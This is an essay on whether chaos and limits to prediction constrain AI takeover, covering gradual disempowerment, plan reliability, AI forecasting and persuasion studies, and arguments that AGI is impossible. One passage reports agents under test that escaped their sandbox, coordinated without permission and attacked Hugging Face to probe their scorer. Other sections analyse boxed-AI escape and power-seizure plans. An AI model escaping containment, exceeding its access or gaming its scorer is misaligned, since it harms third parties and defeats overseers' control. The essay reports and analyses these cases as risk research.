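If defenders learn at this rate, the attackers' total chance of success never gets much above 18%, however many attempts they make, but if attackers learn, success is nearly certain after about 40 attempts. The rates are invented, but they show that the number of attempts matters less than who learns faster from the failures. Defenders also have to notice an attempt before they can learn from it.

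In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks got out of their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents communicated without permission and about 700 joined the attack, mainly, it seems, to find out how their test's automatic scorer worked. OpenAI reports in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the agents obtained limited private data, that its own customers' data and services were unaffected, and that the agents' scores did not improve.

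The agents caused unauthorised harm without long-range foresight. They even misjudged the scorer they were trying to influence, wrongly expecting it to check how they had found an answer. Both sides also learned from failures. The agents shared what they discovered, and some risked their own tasks to get information for the others. OpenAI had closed one route a few days before the attack, but the agents found new ones. OpenAI later stopped the tests and began to strengthen the isolation.

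The incident caused no lasting or catastrophic damage, and it happened in tests with weaker safeguards than OpenAI's public products have. It doesn't show whether such agents could do severe harm when defenders are prepared. OpenAI called it a "warning shot", as did one of the independent investigators in a personal post on the blog Planned Obsolescence. That description seems fair, because the agents needed little foresight to get as far as they did.

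### Harm without a planner

Nobody in Oklahoma was trying to cause earthquakes. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that humanity could lose control of its future in a similar way, without any machine plotting to take it. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
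2. They do so partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, and partly because they depend on human work and thought.
3. If machines replace people in this work, people lose influence of both kinds.
4. These systems already reward some things that are bad for people, and machines may be better at pursuing those rewards.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the money on influencing laws and public opinion, which makes it easier to replace more.
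6. If all the systems drift in this way, people end up unable to command resources or influence events, and perhaps unable to meet their basic needs.

The argument depends mostly on its second step. About 60% of American national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70% of the economy. People earn money by working and spend it on what they want, so companies have to pay attention to them. A government funded by taxes on its citizens' work also has reasons to keep them productive and content. Kulveit and colleagues fear that a government funded by taxes on AI companies would have little reason to give its citizens a say.

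They describe two versions of the outcome. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today, but a shrinking share of economic decisions has anything to do with them. In absolute disempowerment, machines outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people struggle to afford necessities in an economy that looks prosperous.

The process doesn't require anyone to predict much. A company has to know whether a machine will do a job more cheaply this year, and if it refuses to switch, it may lose customers to a competitor that does. Nobody has to foresee or want the result. The three-line argument therefore doesn't apply here, because there is no plan that could fail for lack of a forecast.

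*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) likewise classifies this risk as unintentional, involving many agents and no single defining event. It describes smaller disruptions gradually weakening a society until one critical event sets off a catastrophe. If so, much of the prevention would have to happen after companies have built the AI systems, in how society adopts them and whether it continues to meet people's needs.

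Limits on prediction do make it harder to judge how likely this scenario is, because it is a long-range forecast about a society whose rules are changing. Kulveit and colleagues claim a "substantial risk", which is weaker than saying it will happen, but they give no way to calculate the risk.

Their second step is also open to doubt. Retired people in many countries have incomes and a great deal of political influence without doing paid work. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners live in states that still depend on other people's work, and that nobody has ever seen a state that doesn't. This is true, but then history can't confirm their prediction about a state that doesn't depend on people's work either.

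*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they assume AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose power. Building advanced AI takes stable supplies of chips and electricity, so a serious economic or political crisis might interrupt that progress. People could then have a chance to change course, unless they already depended on the machines too much to manage without them.

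### Recovery and rebound

One commenter on Heninger and Johnson's essay says that chaos mostly limits what people can expect to aim an AI at, and does little to constrain the "much wider space" of things a destructive AI might do. Another commenter gives a good answer to this, which is that if other agents are watching the system and can react quickly, they can cancel the effect of a push with much less intelligence than it took to design, unless the push disables them.

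Repair time can greatly affect how much of the time a system works. Suppose a system runs for 30 days on average before something breaks it. If repairs take a day, it works 97% of the time, but if they take 30 days, it works half of the time. To keep the system down, an attacker has to break it faster than people repair it, or slow the repairs. If those people change their methods, the attacker has to watch what they do and respond, and so needs feedback just as a controller does.

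Disruption can also harm whoever causes it. An AI system runs on computers that need electricity and maintenance, and for now people provide both. An AI system that brought down the power supply might therefore shut itself down too. Even if it survived, it might not get the result it wanted. If the stranger at the dial had wanted position 0, and not just to stop the machine at 5, his random turn would have had only a one-in-seven chance of success.

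The risk that damage will rebound on the attacker is a good reason to think a careful machine would avoid indiscriminate damage, but it deters only an attacker who foresees it. The agents in July 2026 attacked even though they gained nothing from it. The harder it is to predict the consequences of disruption, the less we can rely on attackers to hold back out of self-interest.

Disruption also falls far short of control or extinction, and an agent would need different knowledge to bring about each outcome.

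| Outcome | What the agent has to know | What else it takes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A single failure of any kind | Some push that is likely to break the system, but not the system's exact state | Access, and a system that works in few of its states |
| More frequent failures | Roughly how a lasting change alters the frequencies | The means to keep the change in place |
| A system that stays broken | What the people repairing it are doing, as they do it | Acting faster than they do |
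| One chosen result | The system's state, except where a tool makes this unnecessary | Actions that are strong and precise enough |
| Lasting control | New information about the state for as long as the control lasts | Quick corrections and enough power to overcome resistance |

An agent that contributes to an outcome nobody planned may know nothing about that outcome, so this case doesn't fit into the table. Extinction doesn't fit either, because the knowledge needed depends on the cause.

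Repeated attempts help an attacker who needs only one success, but causing extinction requires success against every community. Suppose a disaster has a 99% chance of destroying each of 1,000 separate communities, independently of the others. On average about ten survive, and the chance that none do is 0.99<sup>1000</sup>, or about 1 in 23,000. An attacker could improve those odds by finding the survivors and trying again, but that would take continuing information about where they are.

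But the independence assumption can fail here too. One cause may reach every community at once, or the survivors may be too few or too scattered to support themselves. A lasting change can also destroy what a single disaster would not. In the fish model, pollution that lowers the growth rate to 0.9 eventually eliminates the stock, whatever its initial size, even if the polluter didn't know there were any fish.

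## Long plans and persuasion when foresight is short

A saboteur can do without foresight, but some plans depend on it completely. AI Impacts describes one from a story that people who worry about AI tell each other. Someone keeps an AI system in a "box", so that it can affect the world only by talking to that person. It says something that makes them use a slightly different tone of voice with the next person they meet. This sets off a sequence of events that no human could understand, which ends with tiny factories that have the power to kill everyone. (AI Impacts could not find the story in writing and relies on what people say.)

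AI Impacts argues that chaos makes the story "ridiculous", and that seems right for this plan. Once the AI system has spoken, it can't observe or correct anything. Each later event has to happen in a particular way, and many depend on chaotic systems. The plan therefore requires exact predictions far ahead, so line 1 of the three-line argument is true here.

But AI Impacts adds that many people's views don't depend on the story. A boxed system that wanted help could also ask for it, watch how the person reacted and try something else the next day. We need to look at more sensible plans than the one in the story to find out how much short foresight limits an agent.

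### A chain of twenty steps

Suppose a plan has 20 steps, all of them necessary, and the agent has a 90% chance of succeeding at each. If the steps are independent, the chance that the whole plan works is

0.9<sup>20</sup> ≈ 12%

An agent that is good at every step therefore fails at the whole plan almost nine times in ten. This is probably the best simple argument that long plans are hard for anyone, however intelligent.

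Forecasters reason in the same way about human plans. For Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the company FutureSearch had its AI forecaster estimate the chance that respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040, as some philanthropists hope. It gave 7%, because scientists would have to deal with more than 200 viruses, the products would have to arrive on time, people would have to use them for a mild illness, and somebody would have to measure the result. If those four conditions were independent and equally likely, each would have about a 51% chance of being met.

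The result changes a great deal if the agent can try again. With one independent retry, a step fails only if both attempts fail, which happens 1% of the time. The chance that the plan works is then

0.99<sup>20</sup> ≈ 82%

Retries are not always possible, though, because some steps are irreversible. A candidate who loses an election can't hold it again the next day, and someone who destroys the only copy of a file can't go back and try a gentler method. An opponent who noticed the first attempt may make the second one harder.

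A failed attempt may also reveal a secret plan. With 20 steps at 90% each, two first attempts fail on average, and the chance that at least one fails is 88%. If people notice half of these failures and each discovery ends the plan, a step succeeds 94.5% of the time.

| What happens after a first failure | Chance of completing a step | Chance of completing all 20 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The plan ends | 90% | 12% |
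| Half the time the plan ends, otherwise the agent retries once | 94.5% | 32% |
| The agent always retries once | 99% | 82% |

All these figures assume that the agent can do each step fairly reliably. The tone-of-voice plan is much less likely to work, because its steps are coincidences that the agent can't influence after the first one. If each of 20 events lies beyond the prediction horizon and happens 40% of the time in the long run, the chance that all of them happen is about 1 in 90 million. Adding one such event to the plan with an 82% chance of success would reduce that chance to 33%.

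An agent that knows it can't predict far ahead would look for plans that have few steps and are easy to retry, and would avoid any that depend on a coincidence far in the future. The limits on prediction therefore hinder plans most when they have to be secret, irreversible and long. A plan to take power from people who would resist it might well be all three, so these limits are a real constraint on such plans.

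### When a long-range forecast is worth having

An agent loses little by lacking a long-range forecast if it can wait for a short-range one and still act in time. A couple planning their wedding for next May illustrates this.

Suppose there is a 40% chance of rain, and that rain without a tent would do £5,000 of damage. A tent costs £1,000 if they book it today, a year ahead. In the final week, they will have a reliable forecast. How much should they pay for an equally reliable forecast today? With it, they would book the tent only if it was going to rain, which would cost them £400 on average (40% of £1,000). Without it, their best choice depends on the price of a tent in the final week.

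| Price in the final week | Best choice without a forecast today | Average cost | Value of a forecast today |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| £1,000 | Wait | £400 | £0 |
| £2,000 | Wait | £800 | £400 |
| No tents left | Book now | £1,000 | £600 |

A perfect forecast a year ahead is worth nothing to someone who can wait and buy a tent at the same price. It becomes valuable only when acting late costs more or is impossible. For the same reason, a long-range forecast is more useful to a company deciding where to build a factory, which it can't move when the market changes, than to one choosing next week's advertisements, which it can easily replace.

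So a long plan doesn't necessarily need long-range forecasts. The foresight it needs depends on how much the agent has to fix in advance. A decade-long project in which every decision is easy to reverse needs little more foresight than a series of short ones, because the agent can use the feedback described earlier to adjust it.

### Diminishing returns to intelligence

The computer scientists Barak and Edelman argued in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* (2022) that superior intelligence helps less as the planning horizon grows. Their argument is about a contest between a machine and people who have machines of their own, while most arguments from chaos are about what a machine could do alone.

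One way to classify goals is by how soon someone can judge the result. By this measure, designing a bridge is a short-term goal because engineers can test the design before anyone builds it. Choosing a strategy to maximise a country's income over a generation is a long-term goal because nobody can judge the strategy with confidence until the country has tried it.

For the sake of argument, they accept that AI systems will far outperform today's humans in many fields, and that some will be able to pursue goals over years. They claim that people would lose control only if, in several important fields, systems with long-term goals were also so much more useful than systems with short-term goals that anyone who used only the second kind would fall badly behind. Otherwise, people could defend themselves with short-term systems, which would design their software, find holes in their security and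 monitor other machines.

Barak and Edelman ask us to imagine two competing companies. One has a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and the other consists entirely of AI. They doubt that the second would have much of an advantage, for the following reasons:

1. Skill at processing information helps less as forecasts reach further ahead, and adds nothing beyond the prediction horizon.
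2. Elaborate strategies are therefore less useful in the real world than in chess. A chess program can sacrifice its queen because it has checked the possible replies, but a company can't list everything that might happen to it.
3. An AI adviser can explain a decision in terms of something people can measure, such as market share. If an AI chief executive's strategy has no short explanation, a board would have to follow it blindly for years.
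4. Long-term strategy is hard to train. If each step carries some risk of a dead end, the chance of ever reaching a reward shrinks exponentially with the number of steps.

The fourth reason is that the risk of failure compounds with each step, as in the chain calculation. With a 10% risk of a dead end at each step, a system in training reaches the reward in 12% of its attempts at a 20-step task, but in only about 1 in 38,000 attempts at a 100-step task. Chess programs can get around this by going back to an earlier position and trying another move, which nobody can do with a real company. Barak and Edelman conclude that AI systems will have a smaller advantage on long tasks, not that such training is impossible.

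For evidence about people, they turn to the tests that Swedish men took when they entered the army. The next table shows how far the average score in each occupation was above the average for all the men, in standard deviations. (About one man in six scores more than one standard deviation above the average.)

| Occupation | Average score above the mean | Longer-term decisions, according to Barak and Edelman? |
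| --- | --- | --- |
| Heads of companies with 10–24 employees | 0.4 | Yes |
| Heads of companies with 25–249 employees | 0.6 | Yes |
| Mayors | 0.6 | Yes |
| Members of parliament | 0.7 | Yes |
| Heads of companies with 250 or more employees | 0.85 | Yes |
| Lawyers and judges | 0.9 | No |
| Political scientists | 0.9 | No |
| Economists | 1.0 | No |
| Doctors | 1.2 | No |

The heads of the largest companies earned about three times as much as the doctors but had lower scores. Barak and Edelman argue that if the ability these tests measure were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1%, about three standard deviations above the average.

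The table is weak evidence for Barak and Edelman's claim. Doctors don't come close to three standard deviations either, although Barak and Edelman think medicine rewards this ability. Medical schools also select students by their grades, while voters and company boards don't choose leaders that way. Among heads of companies, scores rise with the size of the company, the opposite of what we would expect if the ability mattered less in jobs that involve more people and longer plans. The table also covers only the human range, so it can't show what an ability far outside that range would be worth.

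AI Impacts takes the argument seriously but makes several objections. One is that a horizon should reflect how chaotic or complex the system is, not only the number of years. Astronomers predicted the return of Halley's comet decades ahead, while a pinball becomes unpredictable within seconds. Another is that doing as well as possible in a chaotic system can still take just as much skill, because it is hard to find the best rules of thumb and learn when to use them. Each further increase in intelligence does bring less benefit, however. A trade-off could also explain the Swedish scores. If a chief executive needs charisma as well as intelligence, companies will sometimes choose the more charismatic candidate over the more intelligent one.

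AI Impacts thinks humans with narrow AI tools probably couldn't compete with a superintelligence. People are bad at many things that aren't inherently unpredictable, and intelligence still gives some advantage in chaotic systems. Barak and Edelman's argument suggests that the gap between the two is smaller than one might expect, but not that it is close to zero.

One reader of the original essay pointed out that an AI system would need to find only one long-term strategy that gave it a large advantage, so Barak and Edelman would have to show that no such strategy exists. Another objected to the division between short-term and long-term work, because a scientific programme can take decades and a good software engineer plans for years of later changes.

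### Being better than a rival

A limit on foresight applies to everyone, but one side can still be better than the other within that limit. An agent can therefore win a contest without seeing any further ahead than its rivals.

Small advantages add up when a long contest consists of many short rounds. Suppose two companies compete in 101 separate rounds, such as bids for contracts, and the one that wins more of them drives the other out of business. Neither can predict anything beyond the current round. If the first company has a 55% chance of winning each round, it has an 84% chance of winning the contest, even without a long-term strategy.

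Barak and Edelman answer that people will have short-term AI systems too. If those systems reduce the first company's chance of winning each round to 51%, its chance of winning the contest falls to 58%. The disagreement is then about how well people can keep up in each round, and it has little to do with chaos. How well they keep up depends on whether their AI tools are as good as their opponent's, whether they can act on the tools' advice fast enough, and whether the tools do what their owners want. Barak and Edelman expect it to be possible to build powerful systems with only short-term goals, and much of their optimism depends on this.

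### How far ahead people and machines can forecast

In a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say they think people are already close to the best possible performance on some important tasks, because most of the remaining error comes from chance in the events themselves and can't be reduced. They predict that AI will not "meaningfully outperform" trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially if the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. They predict the same for persuading people to act against their own interests.

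Human forecasting records suggest that skill matters a good deal, at least up to a year ahead. *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) tells the story of the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who noticed in the 1980s that respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about the Cold War. Tetlock collected forecasts that he could check and waited for the outcomes. In 2005 he reported that the experts had been no more accurate than a chimpanzee throwing darts, as Harford puts it. He later found a small group, whom he called superforecasters, who did much better.

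A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, described in Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, found that superforecasters could tell events that would happen from events that wouldn't as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. So when ordinary forecasters failed at 300 days, it was largely because they lacked skill rather than because the events were unpredictable.

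Much less is known about longer periods. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people about risks to humanity. Its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate on the 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports only one known study of forecasts 25 years ahead, and it covers only humans.

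AI forecasters have improved quickly. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports quarterly comparisons from mid-2024 to mid-2025 in which the professional forecasters of Metaculus, a forecasting platform, outscored the AI entrants every time, and by more in the last quarter than in the first. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) said that humans were still ahead and projected that AI would pass its professionals by mid-2027. On 5 September 2026, an AI forecaster won the platform's seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Other AI forecasters came second and fifth, and humans came third and fourth. According to Hindustan Times, the developer of the winning system had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it.

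The cup's questions covered at most the next four months, and the humans who entered were not necessarily the world's best. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with one of the AI companies, compares such victories to "exhibition results". A year earlier he doubted that language models could compete with the best people, but he has changed his mind. He thinks their main advantage is the amount of research they can do. A system can do in half an hour what would take him a week, and one read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for a single question.

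The comparison with superforecasters comes from ForecastBench, an ongoing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that, by July 2026, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. If the best of them, from the company Cassi AI, were as accurate as superforecasters, chance alone would produce a gap like the one observed about 41% of the time. Harford gives later scores of 68.9 for superforecasters, 68.8 for the best AI system and 62.8 for ordinary people, where higher is better.

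This evidence has two weaknesses. The superforecasters last took part in 2024 and answered different questions, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment that becomes less reliable each month. The institute acknowledges this and planned a new round for autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* makes the same criticism more forcefully, but Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' predictions.

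The other weakness is in the half of the test that takes its questions from prediction markets, where people bet on events. Forecasters are given the current market price, so a system could score well by repeating it. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that none of the 527 forecasters tested by August had clearly beaten that price, after allowing for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest.

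Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has held so far, because machines have matched trained humans but not outperformed them. Continued equal scores would suggest that both are near a ceiling, but if machines pull ahead, the human record was not the ceiling. We can't yet tell which will happen, and the answer may vary by subject. Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated progress in AI itself, and Astral Codex Ten suggests that this may be because they rely on how often things happened in the past, in a field where extending a trend works better. If so, their error was not irreducible, since a better method would have avoided it.

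These scores also measure something slightly different from what a planner needs, because most of the questions are about what will happen, not what will happen if she does one thing instead of another. About a year before Astral Codex Ten's article, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on "if" questions, and the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The experts quoted in the article believed AI systems were still behind the best humans on such questions.

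Even a correct answer to an "if" question can mislead. Suppose a bad economy makes voters elect the opposition, and the economy is still bad a year later. A forecaster could rightly say that a bad economy is more likely if the opposition wins, although the victory didn't cause it. To measure how well AI systems can tell correlation from causation, the institute is using a computer strategy game, because researchers can go back to a saved position, change one thing and see what happens.

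None of this shows how well an AI system could carry out a plan lasting years. METR measures AI systems by the length of task they can complete, but in hours of skilled human work, not years.

### Persuading many people and controlling one

A plan carried out through other people depends partly on predicting how they will respond. AI Impacts argues that chaos makes this harder. It estimates that small differences in neuron activity typically grow so fast that even a perfect copy of a brain would stop matching the original within about a second. That would rule out one method of manipulation, in which a machine simulates its target, tries thousands of messages on the simulation and sends the one that works best.

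AI Impacts concludes that people are probably harder to "hack" than some writers assume, and thinks it plausible that there is a fairly low limit to how far anyone can be manipulated. It suggests checking this against the most effective brainwashing by humans, but had not done so. Barak and Edelman are also sceptical, and point out that being more intelligent is of limited help in getting a bone from a dog or a toy from a child.

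Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested persuasion directly in four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. A computer then matched them at random with a human persuader or an AI system, without telling them which. The two exchanged text messages for about 14 minutes, and the participant rated the proposal again. Hackenburg and colleagues compared the change in ratings with that of people who had chatted with an AI system about something unrelated to politics.

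The AI systems moved opinions by about 13 points on average. The next table shows how the human persuaders did.

| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved opinions | AI's lead in points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| The best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
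| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had chosen the topics, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for a top prize of £1,000. In coaching, they practised against the AI systems that had beaten them and saw what those systems would have said in their place. Even so, no individual human clearly did better than the AI average.

The AI systems' advantage seems to come from speed. They wrote about 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI systems write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, their lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of factual claims in a conversation strongly predicted how persuasive it was, and inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones.

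This partly supports the idea of a ceiling, since the best humans were as persuasive as the machines when both had the same number of words and the same time. But a real campaign would have no reason to slow its machines down. The result also shows that an AI system can be more persuasive than experts without simulating anyone's brain. The systems had instructions to give people information and could read each reply before writing the next message.

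In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with people who talked about something else, those who talked to a professional canvasser gave 6.6 pence more on average, and those who talked to an AI system gave 21.3 pence more. Narayanan and Kapoor would not count this as persuading people to act against their own interests. They dismissed an earlier test, in which people gave up £20, because people often donate to charity voluntarily. Their prediction about persuasion therefore remains largely untested.

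A campaign can predict an average effect of this kind without predicting what any particular person will do. Suppose it sends messages to 10,000 voters, each of whom has a 40% chance of supporting it, and the messages raise that chance to 45%. The campaign can expect about 500 more supporters. If the voters decide independently, chance will usually change the total by only 50 or so. Nobody can say which voters will change their minds, but chaos in each voter's brain doesn't affect this calculation as long as the frequencies stay stable.

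Someone who needs a particular person to agree is in a much weaker position. Among participants who at first opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with between 24% and 34% after talking to a human. The AI systems did much better than the humans, but still failed slightly more often than they succeeded. If each attempt independently had a 48% chance of success, a persuader who needed any one of five people to agree would succeed 96% of the time, while one who needed all five would succeed 2.5% of the time. These figures come from opinions about policy, and a guard with orders to refuse would presumably be harder to persuade.

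The effects also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants from the first three experiments 5 to 10 months later, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was too small to detect, and neither group had a detectable effect on new donations after about four and a half months.

Lasting control over a chosen person would therefore take continued contact, so the persuader could notice and respond to changes. Hackenburg and colleagues don't know whether repeated conversations would maintain the effect or strengthen it. They paid strangers to take part in their study. Outside an experiment, a persuader would also have to reach the person and keep them talking, while friends and rivals could argue the other side.

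## Arguments that complexity rules out powerful machines

Barak and Edelman accept that machines may far outperform people at many tasks, and claim only that the advantage shrinks as plans get longer. Jobst Landgrebe, who runs an AI software company, and the philosopher Barry Smith make a much stronger claim. Their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022, second edition 2025) argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with the general intelligence of a human being, is mathematically impossible. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith 2026) restates the argument and answers two common objections.

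The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The human brain is a complex system, and so is the world it has to deal with.
2. Nobody can build a mathematical model that predicts the whole behaviour of a complex system accurately enough.
3. A computer can only carry out mathematical models.
4. To match human intelligence, a machine would need such a model of the brain or of the world.
5. So no machine will match human intelligence.
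6. A machine that cannot match human intelligence cannot rule the world.
7. So machines will never rule the world.

The three-line argument appears here twice. First AGI requires an impossible model, and then ruling the world requires an impossible AGI.

### What makes a system complex

Landgrebe and Smith use "complex" in a special sense. The philosopher Jonathan Simon sets out their book's seven criteria for complexity in his *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)* (2023).

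| Property | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| Evolution | Parts come and go, and the ways they interact can change |
| Varied parts | Different parts play different roles, like the molecules in a cell, and may change roles |
| Overlapping forces | All four fundamental forces of physics are at work |
| Non-ergodicity | Averages over the possible states don't reveal the path of one system |
| Drivenness | A supply of energy keeps the system from settling down |
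| Context-dependence | The border between the system and its surroundings keeps shifting |
| Chaos | Small differences between starting states grow |

Heninger's pinball table is chaotic but lacks most of the other properties, so the results about simple chaotic systems don't automatically apply to a brain or an economy.

The 2026 paper relies mostly on non-ergodicity. A process is ergodic if one long run gives the same average as many separate runs. Landgrebe and Smith borrow an example of a non-ergodic process from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round of a game, a gambler's money is equally likely to grow by 50% or shrink by 40%. The average over all possible gamblers grows by 5% a round. But one win and one loss multiply a gambler's money by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so a typical gambler loses about 5% a round. If everyone starts with £100, the average after 100 rounds is about £13,000, while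 the typical gambler has 52p.

We can calculate all this because the rules of the game are simple and fixed, so non-ergodicity alone doesn't stop anyone from modelling a process. Landgrebe and Smith say that real complex systems are different, but their argument has to rely on change as well as non-ergodicity. A system that learns from data has a mathematical guarantee of doing well on new cases only if they come from the same distribution as the old ones. Landgrebe and Smith argue that this condition is never met in human life.

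The missing guarantee is a problem for anyone who wants to prove that a machine is reliable. But a machine can work well without a guarantee, and people also learn from a past that differs from the future. Landgrebe and Smith reply that a human brain can respond adequately to such situations "without any preparation", which is what they mean by intelligence. But they are strict materialists, so they accept that a physical object can do this, and the remaining question is whether anyone could build another object that can.

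### Whether anyone could build the model

In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023), William Rapaport, a computer scientist at Smith's university, divides line 2 into two claims. The first is that no mathematical method known today can fully model a complex system, and the second is that no such method could ever exist. An impossibility result needs the second claim, but Rapaport thinks the book supports only the first.

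Landgrebe and Smith's book describes mathematical impossibility as following from mathematics itself, and gives Turing's halting theorem as an example. It contains no comparable proof about complex systems. They argue that modelling such systems would take a more far-reaching discovery than calculus, and cite the physicists Feynman and Heisenberg, who ruled such a discovery out. Rapaport compares this argument to saying that nobody can reach the moon because no ladder is long enough. He answers that people before Newton might have said the same about calculus.

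The 2026 paper doesn't discuss Rapaport, but part of it bears on his objection. Some critics argue that the brain is a physical system and that a computer could in principle simulate any physical system. Landgrebe and Smith make three replies:

- The principle about simulating physical systems is a conjecture, which nobody has proved.
- To run the simulation, someone would need the right equations and the starting state of about 10<sup>26</sup> particles, and nobody can obtain these.
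- Even an exact simulation would reproduce only one brain's path, and would not predict the world around it.

The second reply seems right and answers these critics well. But it describes a practical obstacle, which Landgrebe and Smith themselves call "in-practice unobtainability". This is close to what Rapaport said they had shown, although they still describe AGI as mathematically impossible. Whether the obstacle is permanent depends on what engineers can learn to do. The third reply doesn't help Landgrebe and Smith, because a machine that behaved exactly like a particular person would be as intelligent as that person, and neither the machine nor the person would need to predict the world.

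Simon adds that scientists rarely need exact solutions. The equations for three bodies attracting each other by gravity have no usable general exact solution, yet NASA has hit one asteroid with a spacecraft and brought back material from another. This is weak evidence about brains, because the solar system has few of the seven properties and spacecraft can correct their course. But it does show that a system can be modeled adequately even when its equations have no usable exact solution.

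### Whether a machine would need the model

Line 4 has two possible justifications, which Simon calls the argument from coping and the argument from emulation.

According to the first argument, people cope with complex systems such as the weather and the stock market, and a machine could do so only with an accurate model of them. Simon asks in what sense people cope with a hurricane. Their best tools are imperfect computer models. If using those models counts as coping, a machine can use imperfect models too. If it doesn't, people can't cope with hurricanes, and a machine doesn't have to do so to match human intelligence.

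The second justification is that a machine could match human intelligence only by emulating the human brain. Simon distinguishes copying a particular thing from making another thing of the same kind. Meteorologists may be unable to predict where a particular hurricane will reach land, yet they can simulate a storm that behaves as hurricanes generally do. Similarly, uploading a particular person's mind to a computer may require an accurate copy of her brain, but building an intelligent machine only requires making something that belongs to the broad class of systems with human-level intelligence.

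Rapaport makes a similar objection about accuracy. Landgrebe and Smith write that "inexact predictions are insufficient" for a machine that replaces people in complex tasks, and that self-driving cars need the reliability of a mathematical proof. Human drivers don't have that reliability. Rapaport would compare the total number of serious accidents involving human drivers with the total for self-driving cars, and he expects the best self-driving cars might avoid some human errors but make new ones. He also thinks an intelligent system has to ignore most of what is going on, because it could never act if it tried to account for everything. A hot-air balloonist, for example, relies on coarse-graining instead of tracking the atoms in the balloon.

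Landgrebe and Smith could fall back on the weaker claim that an intelligent machine must be complex. Simon doubts that this would rule out computers. While a neural network is learning, for example, its internal settings keep changing, small differences can lead it to different results, and it can get stuck in one region of the possible settings. He argues that the seven properties therefore don't clearly separate brains from machines, though he doesn't claim to have shown that such a network could be intelligent.

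### From no general intelligence to no danger

Line 6 can be false even if every line before it is true. Governing the world as a state governs a country may well require general intelligence. But the book's subtitle is "Artificial Intelligence without Fear", and people can have good reason to fear machines that will never govern anything.

Some of the harm comes from how people behave when they rely on machines. In 1995, the cruise ship Royal Majesty was sailing from Bermuda to Boston when its GPS antenna stopped working properly. The ship drifted off course for more than thirty hours, but the crew trusted the automatic system and missed the warning signs until the ship ran aground. Nobody was hurt. The equipment was not intelligent by anyone's standard, and its failure would not have mattered if the officers had kept checking the ship's position.

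The same could happen to more general skills. People who let a machine do their reading and writing may get out of practice at following a long argument, and then be less able to notice when the machine is wrong. Narrow systems can also flood the news with falsehoods or help a government watch its citizens. None of this requires a machine that can outwit people. The damage can build up through choices that seemed convenient at the time, as in Kulveit and colleagues' account of gradual disempowerment.

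Rapaport points out that a machine could fail to understand a pun and still "rule the world". He is not worried about superintelligence, but he thinks people should be cautious about present systems, whose decisions are often impossible to explain and which pick up biases from their training data. Landgrebe and Smith see the main challenge as finding new work for people whose jobs machines take over, and expect society to manage it. Yet in their 2026 paper they blame AI-written code for frequent outages, such as Amazon's in March 2026. They mean this as evidence that the machines lack intelligence, but it is also evidence that such machines can do damage.

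### A theorem about learning to imitate people

Landgrebe and Smith don't have a proof like Turing's, but a group of cognitive scientists and computer scientists claims to have one. In *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) argue that creating a machine with human-like cognition by learning from data is intractable. In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Guerzhoy (2024) sets out their theorem and disputes what it shows.

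In the theorem, an engineer can collect as many examples as she likes of situations and of what people did in them. She has to produce a program A, no longer than a fixed length, such that

Pr[A(s) ∈ B<sub>s</sub>] ≥ |B<sub>s</sub>| / |B| + ε(n)

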